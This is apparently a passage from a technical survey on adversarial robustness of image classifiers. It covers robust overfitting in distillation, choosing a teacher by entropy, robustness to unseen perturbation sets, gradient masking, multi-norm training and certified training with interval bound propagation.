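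Real datasets are far from meeting the theorems' numerical conditions. The dimension d must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of images. For CIFAR-10 that square is 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 values. The number of unlearnable images must be smaller than log d, which is about 8 for 3,072 values, whereas Lee and Chung found thousands for a ResNet-18. The theorems are best read as showing that the mechanism can occur, and experiments are needed to test whether it occurs in real training.

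### Tests with real and simulated images

Lee and Chung first simulated the model with 200 training images. Adversarial training and the confident teacher produced students with 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but these students' robust accuracy on test images collapsed as the share of unlearnable images grew. Students of the uncertain teacher stayed robust. The simulated patches had only 100 dimensions, far fewer than the theorems require, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on those extreme conditions.

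They then ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, counting an image as learnable if all 60 of their ResNet-18s had classified it correctly under attack, and unlearnable if all 60 had misclassified it. They started with only learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images under both plain adversarial training and distillation from the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%, and the student never fitted all its training images. This is a good test because it changes the training images directly, though it uses only one teacher of each kind.

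Varying the attack bound also tests the theory, because smaller bounds leave fewer images unlearnable. At 8/255, the student of the Chen teacher was 13.6 points more robust than the student of the Gowal teacher. The difference fell to 6.6 points at 4/255 and 0.7 points at 2/255, where hardly any unlearnable images remain. The theory predicts this pattern, but so would any explanation in which overfitting becomes milder as the attack gets weaker.

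Lee and Chung also looked at which test images lose their robustness during plain adversarial training. About 10% of the test set was robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The final network still classified more than 95% of these images correctly without an attack, but its accuracy on them fell to almost zero under attacks at the full perturbation bound. This is what we would expect if the network had learned the real signal and then memorised noise.

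### How much early stopping recovers

For their broadest comparison, Lee and Chung ran five distillation methods with two teachers. The confident teacher was a WideResNet-70-16 from Gowal and colleagues, with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and an average entropy of 0.059 on unlearnable images. The uncertain teacher was the larger Chen network, a WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71% accuracy and an entropy of 1.882, where the maximum for ten classes is 2.303. At the end of training, students of the confident teacher averaged 40.68% under AutoAttack, and students of the uncertain teacher averaged 50.59%.

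Those results come from final checkpoints, which few people who want a robust network would keep after a run has overfitted. Lee and Chung also report how far each student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from its peak. Adding that drop to the final accuracy gives the student's peak accuracy, so the two teachers can be compared under early stopping.

| Method | Confident teacher, final | Uncertain teacher, final | Final difference | Difference at peak |
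|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 41.51% | 54.14% | 12.6 | 5.0 |
| IAD | 42.01% | 52.90% | 10.9 | 4.0 |
| RSLAD | 40.26% | 54.30% | 14.0 | 6.9 |
| AdaAD | 42.20% | 56.41% | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| IGDM | 46.33% | 57.09% | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| Average | 42.46% | 54.97% | 12.5 | 5.8 |

Early stopping would recover 6.7 of the 12.5 points. The other 5.8 are a large difference in this field, and the less robust teacher produces the better student with every method. Robust overfitting can't account for this remaining gap, which was already there when each student was at its best. The theory does little to explain it either, because in its model the student first learns the signal equally well from both teachers and the harm comes later.

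A similar correction may apply to the students of the four teachers at the start of this section. If their AutoAttack figures also come from the end of training, and their accuracy fell as much under AutoAttack as under PGD, the students of the Chen, Rebuffi, Bartoldson and Gowal teachers would have peaked at about 52.4%, 51.1%, 49.5% and 48.1%. TRADES overfits too, by a net 3.6 points in Lee and Chung's later experiments, which would put its peak at around 50%. The confident teachers' students would still be less robust than a network trained with TRADES, but the gap would shrink to a point or two.

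### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

Lee and Chung propose choosing the teacher with the highest entropy on the unlearnable images. Finding those images with 60 trained networks would defeat the purpose, so they use a shortcut:

1. Train one reference network of the student's architecture with plain adversarial training, and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.
2. Collect the training images that this network gets wrong under attack. Call this set U.
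3. Make an adversarial example $\tilde x$ for each of these images by running ten steps of PGD against that network.
4. Compute each candidate teacher's average entropy on them:

$$H(U) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}\Big(-\sum_c f_T(\tilde x)_c \log f_T(\tilde x)_c\Big)$$

Across 19 public teachers, this score had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. It worked about as well when the reference network was trained with TRADES. The method requires one extra training run, which takes less compute than distilling from every candidate.

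The criterion has had a fairly easy test so far. Fifteen of the 19 teachers are the same ones whose results suggested the link between confidence and failure in Lee and Chung's earlier study. All of them are also robust and reasonably accurate. This matters because a teacher that gave every class the same probability would get the highest possible score but teach the student nothing. The criterion can therefore help choose among models only after they have been checked for robustness and accuracy.

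The two Chen networks, which are among the best teachers in both studies, were trained by low-temperature distillation. They learned from soft labels, which may be why they are uncertain. A simple experiment would be to raise the softmax temperature of the Bartoldson or Gowal teacher until its average entropy matched Chen's. If its student then did as well as one taught by a Chen network, the problem would be general overconfidence. If not, it would matter which images the teacher is uncertain about, as the theory implies.

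### Capacity in a narrower form

The theory revives the capacity explanation in a more precise form, in which a teacher does harm when its confidence comes from features the student can't represent, regardless of the overall difference in size. This would explain why the Rebuffi teacher works well despite its 267 million parameters, since its entropy on the unlearnable images is 1.58. The Gowal teacher has about a seventh as many parameters, but its entropy on those images is only 0.20.

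One of Lee and Chung's experiments shows that capacity can't be the full explanation. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and used two checkpoints from the same run as teachers for new ResNet-18s. The checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy reduced overfitting in the student, while the last checkpoint made it worse. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so the last checkpoint couldn't have been using features that the student lacked the capacity to learn. It had presumably become confident by memorising its training images, which a ResNet-18 can do even when their labels are random.

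Confident labels on hard images seem to be the common cause of worse students, and a teacher can become confident either by having more capacity or by memorising. To isolate the effect of student capacity, someone could distil the same confident teacher into students of increasing size. If the labels do harm because the student is too small to learn these images, the harm should fade as the student gets larger.

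Both studies come from the same two researchers and use largely the same teachers, so an independent replication would be valuable. The results of Seguin and colleagues and of Maroto and colleagues fit the part of the explanation about confidence. Maroto and colleagues' ResNet-18 teachers worked best before they became overconfident on their training images. Neither group looked separately at the images a student can't learn, and that part of the explanation most needs independent testing.

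## Tests and proofs for attacks not used in training

Distilled students keep most of their robustness when an attacker uses a new algorithm within the perturbation set they trained on, but lose about half of it when the perturbation set itself changes. Eight ResNet-18 students of one teacher scored between 40.6% and 50.4% under AutoAttack, but averaged 18.3% to 27.2% across six attacks that make other kinds of changes. Papers often use "unseen attacks" for both cases, which can make a claim of general robustness look better tested than it is. Certified training replaces the search for attacks with a proof, but the proof also covers only one perturbation set.

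### New algorithms and new perturbation sets

Suppose an attack algorithm A changes an image x by A(x), and this change always lies inside the perturbation set Δ. Then

$$L(\theta, x+A(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Adversarial training is meant to make the right-hand side small. If the maximum cross-entropy for an image is below 0.69, the true class has a probability above one half for every perturbation in Δ. Every attack that stays inside Δ, including any developed later, then fails on that image.

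PGD only estimates the maximum loss, and a low loss on training images doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones. A better algorithm therefore usually finds some extra adversarial examples, and how many depends on how close the training attack came to the maximum. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with a single-step attack had 0% accuracy under PGD, even though both attacks were limited to the same set of perturbations.

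The training objective includes only perturbations in the allowed set Δ, so it does not train the network to resist others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that robust training changes which features are acceptable, because a feature must still predict the class after an allowed perturbation. A feature that still predicts the class after small changes to every pixel may fail to do so after a large change to a few pixels or a rotation.

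Bounds in different norms allow very different changes. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. The table shows the changes allowed by three common bounds for CIFAR-10, on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Bound | Largest change to one value | Change to each value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 127 | 2.3 |
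| ℓ1, 12 | 255 | 1.0 |

An ℓ2 attacker can change one value by 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ bound allows, while shifting every value by 8 produces a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 bound. None of the three sets contains another. Rotations fall even further outside all three, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change some values by 200 or more without changing what the picture shows.

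### Why repeated PGD runs find similar examples

Near any one image, the loss of an adversarially trained network is often nearly linear in the pixel values. If it were exactly linear, each component of the gradient would have the same sign everywhere in the perturbation set, and every PGD run would push a given pixel value in the same direction. A pixel's perturbation that starts anywhere between −8 and +8 would need at most eight steps of size 2 to reach the edge, so after eight steps all the runs would be at the same corner of the set, wherever they started.

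The loss of a real network is curved, so different runs can end at different corners, but their losses are often similar. Hamidi and Ye blame this lack of variety for the poor resistance of adversarially trained networks to unseen attacks. In their test on one image, the losses of ten PGD examples had a standard deviation of 3.4, compared with 7.5 for ten examples from SVGD, the method AT-AKA uses to push attacked copies apart. But the average PGD loss of 41.2 means the network gave the true class a probability of about $10^{-18}$. This suggests they attacked a network with little or no robustness, so the result may not apply to robust networks.

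Adversarial training needs examples close to the worst case, and it doesn't matter if those examples are similar to one another. More variety helps only if it uncovers worse examples that PGD misses. SVGD's copies obey the same 8/255 bound as PGD's, so training on them doesn't expose the network to rotations or large changes to a few pixels.

### PGD, AutoAttack and query-based attacks on the same students

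A query-based attacker can't see a network's parameters or gradients, so it submits altered images and observes the outputs. Lee and Chung ran three such attacks on ResNet-18 students of the Gowal teacher, the WideResNet-28-10 that most distillation methods make poor use of. RayS uses only the class the network chooses. Square Attack and SPSA also use the class scores, and SPSA estimates the gradient from them. The query limit per image was 40,000 for RayS and SPSA and 5,000 for Square Attack. All the attacks in the table stay within the perturbation bound used in training, 8/255.

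| Method | PGD | AutoAttack | RayS | Square Attack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 42.18% | 40.79% | 46.42% | 49.57% | 51.26% |
| IAD | 42.16% | 40.70% | 46.49% | 49.50% | 51.28% |
| RSLAD | 42.03% | 40.57% | 48.21% | 50.89% | 52.93% |
| AKD | 42.38% | 40.95% | 46.82% | 49.68% | 50.95% |
| AdaAD | 44.65% | 43.27% | 48.68% | 52.08% | 53.44% |
| IGDM | 48.58% | 44.76% | 49.67% | 52.01% | 53.83% |
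| SAAD-C | 51.91% | 49.72% | 55.57% | 58.96% | 60.19% |
| SAAD | 52.89% | 50.35% | 55.47% | 58.61% | 60.00% |

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points, so robustness to PGD carries over well to stronger algorithms. The query-based attacks are weaker than PGD against every student, which is reassuring because an attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who can't. The gap is narrowest for the IGDM student, where RayS comes within 1.1 points of PGD. That student also loses the most accuracy in the switch to AutoAttack, so PGD seems slightly less effective against it than against the others.

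SAAD and its variant SAAD-C, which weight training images by the teacher's uncertainty, are the most accurate methods under every attack. SAAD-C is slightly more accurate than SAAD under the query-based attacks but less accurate under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher, which affects accuracy under attack more when the attack is weak.

### Masked gradients, randomness and adaptive attacks

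A network's gradients are masked if they don't lead an attack to the adversarial examples that exist. The gradients may be almost zero, as in defensive distillation, or they may be noisy or point in unhelpful directions. Attacks that rely on them then fail and robust accuracy looks high, but an attacker with a better search can still fool the network.

Some results point to this problem because they would be impossible if the attacks worked properly:

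- A single-step attack succeeds more often than PGD with the same bound.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than one that uses them.
- Accuracy stays high as the bound grows. At a bound of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes has to fall to about 10%.

Ullah and colleagues' MTKD-AR student learned from clean images, and its teachers trained with a perturbation bound of 0.1. On handwritten digits, the student's accuracy under PGD was 92.98% at 0.1, 90.06% at 0.2 and 89.33% at 0.3. Mądry and colleagues' network reached the same accuracy at 0.3, but it had trained against PGD at that bound. It is far more likely that the attacks on the MTKD-AR student failed than that it learned this robustness from clean images.

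MTKD-AR's design also mixes up the two kinds of unseen attack, because its four teachers were trained on different attack algorithms but with the same perturbation bound. A teacher that truly resisted PGD would need little extra protection against the weaker single-step attacks.

Randomness, such as the dropout that DARHT keeps on at test time, can also hide adversarial examples from attacks. Suppose the useful signal in the gradient for one pixel value is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, then moves that value in the right direction 54% of the time. Averaging the gradient over 100 random draws reduces the noise's standard deviation to the size of the signal, which raises that figure to 84%.

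Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. If an attacked image fools a randomized network on 60% of draws, someone who can submit the image five times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Robust accuracy based on one draw would greatly overstate the protection.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to get around whatever makes standard attacks fail. Carlini and Wagner's attack on defensive distillation was adaptive because it restored the missing gradients. For a network with random parts, an attack can recover useful gradients by averaging them over many random draws. AutoAttack isn't adaptive in this sense because it uses the same settings for every model.

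Most distilled students are ordinary networks with no random parts, so AutoAttack is usually a good test of them. AT-AKA's student needs closer testing, because its accuracy dropped much more from PGD to AutoAttack than that of any student in the table. A useful adaptive test would attack the differences between its logits, with many restarts and more steps, to see whether accuracy falls further.

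### Six attacks with new perturbation sets

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, built a benchmark for robust networks under conditions that differ from training. One part keeps the training attack but changes the images, for example by adding blur or using photographs from another source. The other keeps the original test images and uses six attacks that go beyond the training set's bound:

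| Attack | What it changes | Bound on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger ℓ∞ | every pixel value, by more than in training | 12/255 |
| ℓ2 | pixel values, with a limit on Euclidean length | 0.5 |
| PPGD | pixel values, with a limit on perceived difference | 0.5 |
| LPA | the same as PPGD, with a different search | 0.5 |
| StAdv | the positions of pixels, which distorts shapes | 0.05 |
| ReColor | the colours of the image | 0.06 |

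PPGD and LPA measure perceived difference with LPIPS, which compares the internal features a neural network computes for two images. These bounds apply to networks trained at ℓ∞ 8/255. The benchmark reports mean accuracy over the six attacks, which is more lenient than counting only the images that a network classifies correctly under all six.

Li and colleagues evaluated 706 robust models. Those trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ bound lost an average of 18 points when the perturbation set changed, and those trained with an ℓ2 bound lost 42. Models with higher accuracy under the training attack generally had higher accuracy under the new conditions too, but robustness to ℓp attacks did not predict robustness to the four attacks outside the ℓp family well.

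A larger network helped very little against the new attacks. The benchmark includes two networks trained with the same recipe, a WideResNet-28-10 and a WideResNet-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters. The larger network was 3.4 points more robust under the training attack (70.7% versus 67.3%) but only 0.6 points more robust over the six new attacks (35.8% versus 35.2%). Li and colleagues also found limited or no benefit from extra data, image augmentation and newer architectures. A few training methods did better than expected from the overall trend.

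One exception was a WideResNet-34-20 trained with a method called HE, which scored 53.8% under the training attack and 46.2% over the six new ones. It rose from 70th place to 3rd in the ranking under the new conditions. HE may offer real protection, but the benchmark uses the same attacks on every model, so an outlier like this needs an adaptive test.

Lee and Chung ran the benchmark on the same eight ResNet-18 students as in the query-based tests.

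| Method | AutoAttack | Average over six new attacks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79% | 18.25% | 45% |
| IAD | 40.70% | 18.63% | 46% |
| RSLAD | 40.57% | 20.77% | 51% |
| AKD | 40.95% | 18.25% | 45% |
| AdaAD | 43.27% | 20.62% | 48% |
| IGDM | 44.76% | 24.83% | 55% |
| SAAD-C | 49.72% | 26.06% | 52% |
| SAAD | 50.35% | 27.19% | 54% |

The two accuracy columns have a correlation of 0.94, so a method that helps the student inside the training set also tends to help outside it. RSLAD and IGDM do better on the new attacks than their AutoAttack results suggest. RSLAD is the least robust of the eight under AutoAttack but beats ARD by 2.5 points on the six new attacks.

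SAAD probably helps against some of the four attacks that don't use ℓp bounds, as well as the two that do. It leads ARD by 8.9 points on average across the six attacks. If that lead came only from the two ℓp attacks, it would have to average about 27 points on them, but SAAD's lead under AutoAttack is 9.6 points. Only separate results for each attack would confirm this.

A WideResNet-34-10 from the benchmark, trained with TRADES, scored 26.5% over the six attacks, slightly less than the SAAD student, which has a quarter as many parameters. A PreActResNet-18 from the benchmark, trained with a fast single-step method and no teacher, scored 24.8%, more than five of the eight students. Distillation from a badly matched teacher can therefore make a small network less robust to new perturbation sets too, compared with training without a teacher. No comparable results exist for students of the Chen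 teachers, which work much better under AutoAttack.

### CAT-AKA in fog

Hamidi and Ye tested CAT-AKA, the version of AT-AKA in which equal-sized networks train each other, against the PGD, Carlini–Wagner and Fog attacks. The Fog attack, from 2019, adds fog to the picture and adjusts the fog's pattern to fool the network, which makes it a stronger test than random fog. Its perturbation set was not used in training.

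The best CAT-AKA ResNet-18 was 46.79% accurate on CIFAR-10 images with fog added. The three comparison ensembles, trained with standard adversarial methods, all did worse, with two scoring 39.48% and 42.80%. On CIFAR-100, the best ResNet-18 scored 25.79%, against 15.48% and 21.47% for two of the ensembles. Hamidi and Ye give 8/255 as the bound for all these tests but don't explain how it applies to fog, so these percentages are hard to compare with results from other papers.

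Size made little difference here as well. WideResNet-34-10 has four times as many parameters as ResNet-18, but with the same method its best scores in fog were only 2.6 points higher on CIFAR-10 (49.40%) and 1.6 points higher on CIFAR-100 (27.40%). The two networks used different learning rates and weight decay, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The fog results are some evidence that varied training examples help with new perturbation sets. But CAT-AKA also differs from the comparison methods in other ways, including how the networks teach each other. Repeating the fog test after training CAT-AKA on PGD examples instead of SVGD examples would show whether the variety matters.

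Hamidi and Ye's claim that AT-AKA gives small students general robustness has much weaker support. They tested these students only with a single-step attack, PGD and AutoAttack, all at ℓ∞ 8/255. AutoAttack includes algorithms not used in training, one of which uses no gradients. None of the tests involved a larger bound, another norm, fog or rotations. CAT-AKA's fog results don't show whether these students are robust to fog, because CAT-AKA has no large teachers and trains its networks differently.

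### Training against several norms at once

Training can also cover more than one perturbation set. The usual measure is then union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in all the sets. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy for any single norm (*S2O*, 2026), but it can be much lower. If a network resists ℓ∞ attacks on half of the images and ℓ1 attacks on half, its union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how much the two halves overlap.

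Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that defences against one type of change to the input can make a network more vulnerable to others. They also proved that some trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. To see how this can happen, suppose each input belongs to class A or B and contains one strong value, which is +1 for A and −1 for B, and 1,000 faint values, which average +0.03 for A and −0.03 for B.

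- An ℓ∞ attacker with a bound of 0.06 takes an input from A and lowers every faint value by 0.06. The strong value is still about +1, but the faint ones now average −0.03.
- An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 takes an input from B and raises the strong value from −1 to +1. The faint values still average −0.03.

The two perturbed inputs look the same, so any label is wrong for one of them. A classifier can resist ℓ∞ attacks by relying on the strong value, or ℓ1 attacks by relying on the faint ones, but it can't fully resist both, even with more parameters.

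Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, compare three ways of training on several norms. Training on the worst example from any norm gives good union accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. Averaging the losses over the norms keeps more clean accuracy but gives lower union accuracy. Picking one norm at random for each example takes about as long as ordinary adversarial training and gives slightly better union accuracy than averaging, but worse than worst-case training.

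With the three bounds in the earlier table, Jiang and Singh found that the main conflict is between ℓ∞ and ℓ1. When they took a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks and trained it on ℓ1 attacks, it lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness after a single pass through the data. Their method, RAMP, reduces this loss:

1. Attack each image once within the ℓ∞ bound and once within the ℓ1 bound, and compute the network's probabilities $p_\infty$ and $p_1$.
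2. Select the images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack.
3. On those images, lower $\mathrm{KL}(p_\infty\,\|\,p_1)$, so that the output under the ℓ1 attack moves towards the output under the ℓ∞ attack.
4. For every image, also lower the cross-entropy on whichever of the two attacked versions has the higher loss.

The third step is much like distillation, except that the network's own output under one attack is the soft label for its output under the other. When training from scratch, RAMP also runs an epoch of ordinary training alongside each epoch of adversarial training. In each layer, it adds part of the ordinary update to the adversarial one if the two point in similar directions, which recovers some clean accuracy.

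A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 44.6% union accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone must be at least 44.6%, slightly below the 46.46% of Lee and Chung's TRADES network. At these bounds, a small network can therefore gain protection against two more norms while losing little ℓ∞ robustness. Jiang and Singh also report 26.1% union accuracy against a range of attacks not used in training, so training on several norms helps with new perturbation sets but leaves most images vulnerable.

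It isn't clear whether this protection lowers ℓ∞ accuracy more in small networks than in large ones. RAMP reached up to 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning networks that were already robust, but comparing this with 44.6% doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the training also differed. *S2O* trained a PreActResNet-18 with RAMP and an extra penalty based on the statistics of the weights. It improved on the best earlier union accuracy at two sets of bounds, but didn't vary network size in that experiment. A fair test would train networks of several sizes on one norm and on all three, and compare how much ℓ∞ accuracy each one loses.

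Nobody seems to have distilled an ℓ∞ teacher, an ℓ2 teacher and an ℓ1 teacher into one small student. Methods with several teachers vary the architecture, the starting weights, the attacked copies or the attack algorithm, but not the norm. Such a student would face the conflict in the example above, since its teachers could rely on different features. Its loss would need to use each teacher only on attacks that teacher can handle, as MTARD uses its accurate teacher only on clean images.

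### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change inside a given perturbation set can alter the network's answer for a particular image. It holds against every attack within that set, known or unknown, so masked gradients and weak attacks can't invalidate it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

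Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a simple way to get a certificate. It starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take, then calculates lower and upper bounds on the output of every unit, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the true class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, no attack within these pixel ranges can succeed.

The intervals are often too wide because IBP doesn't track how different units depend on the same pixels. Suppose a pixel x can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, the logit for cat is x and the logit for dog is x − 0.1. The cat logit is always higher by 0.1. But IBP computes the two ranges separately, 0.4 to 0.6 for cat and 0.3 to 0.5 for dog, so it can't rule out that the dog logit is higher by 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative for this kind of reason. More exact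 methods split the problem into smaller cases and check each one, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by minimizing the loss at the worst logits within the IBP bounds. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, while the loss under PGD is a lower bound. Training on the IBP loss alone greatly reduces clean accuracy, so recent methods combine the IBP and PGD losses.

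### Distillation for certified training

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, published in June, replaced the PGD part of this mixture with distillation from a robust teacher. The loss of their method, AD-CERT, is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x)\,\|\,f_S(x')\big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

where x′ comes from a PGD attack on the student. The first term is the distillation part of ARD at a temperature of 1. The IBP term uses only the true label, so the teacher's mistakes can't affect the calculation of the bounds.

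Melis and colleagues suggest that soft labels help because they give the student a finite target. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the logits grows. If the teacher gives cat a probability of 0.70 and dog 0.28, the loss is lowest when the difference between the student's logits for the two classes is log(0.70/0.28), or 0.92, so training does not push the difference beyond that.

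The teacher and student were convolutional networks with the same seven-layer design. The table compares AD-CERT with MTL-IBP, which uses a similar mixture without a teacher, and with CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method for certified training. All perturbation bounds use the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and bound | Teacher, clean / AutoAttack | AD-CERT, clean / AutoAttack | AD-CERT, certified | MTL-IBP, certified | CC-DIST, certified |
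|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% / 98.97% | 99.25% / 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.37% | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% / 93.83% | 98.85% / 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.90% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 79.21% / 68.39% | 65.08% | 64.41% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 41.99% | 53.69% / 36.69% | 35.84% | 35.41% | 35.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 33.16% | 40.06% / 31.14% | 28.19% | 27.73% | 27.88% |

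The verifier could not prove the teachers robust on any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. AD-CERT distills their empirical robustness into a student that a verifier can check. For example, at 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%.

However, the teacher adds little, since AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only 0.1 to 0.7 points above MTL-IBP's. In a separate experiment with the same student settings at 8/255, AD-CERT reached 35.60%, which would more than halve its lead. The certificate also lowers clean accuracy, to almost 20 points below the teacher's at this bound. SortNet, a network designed so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, reached 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255 without a teacher, so architecture mattered more than distillation there.

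CC-DIST, by De Palma, trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its final probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 2/255, its clean accuracy is 81.55%, compared with 79.21% for AD-CERT. When Melis and colleagues trained networks with both methods, using the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.4 points higher at that bound. But they had chosen the settings for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST's published certified accuracy is only half a point lower than AD-CERT's.

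These experiments also confirm that training on attacked images is essential. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term and trained students only to match the teacher on clean images. At 8/255, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.52%, compared with 41.64% when trained on attacked images instead and 42.48% for its teacher.

The teacher and student were the same size, so these results don't show that a large teacher can help certify a smaller student. Small networks might be at less of a disadvantage in certification, because the errors in IBP's intervals grow with depth. The margin bound in *MMT-ARD* would also give a certificate for a student of any size, if someone could prove a low enough upper bound on the student's Lipschitz constant.

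A certificate gives no guarantee outside its perturbation set. A proof at ℓ∞ 8/255 doesn't cover a change of 9/255, a rotation or fog. It does cover every change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 8/255, because no single value can then move by more than that, but the usual ℓ2 bound is 0.5, about sixteen times larger. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) extends certified training to several norms. This widens the guarantee, but someone must still specify the possible changes in advance.
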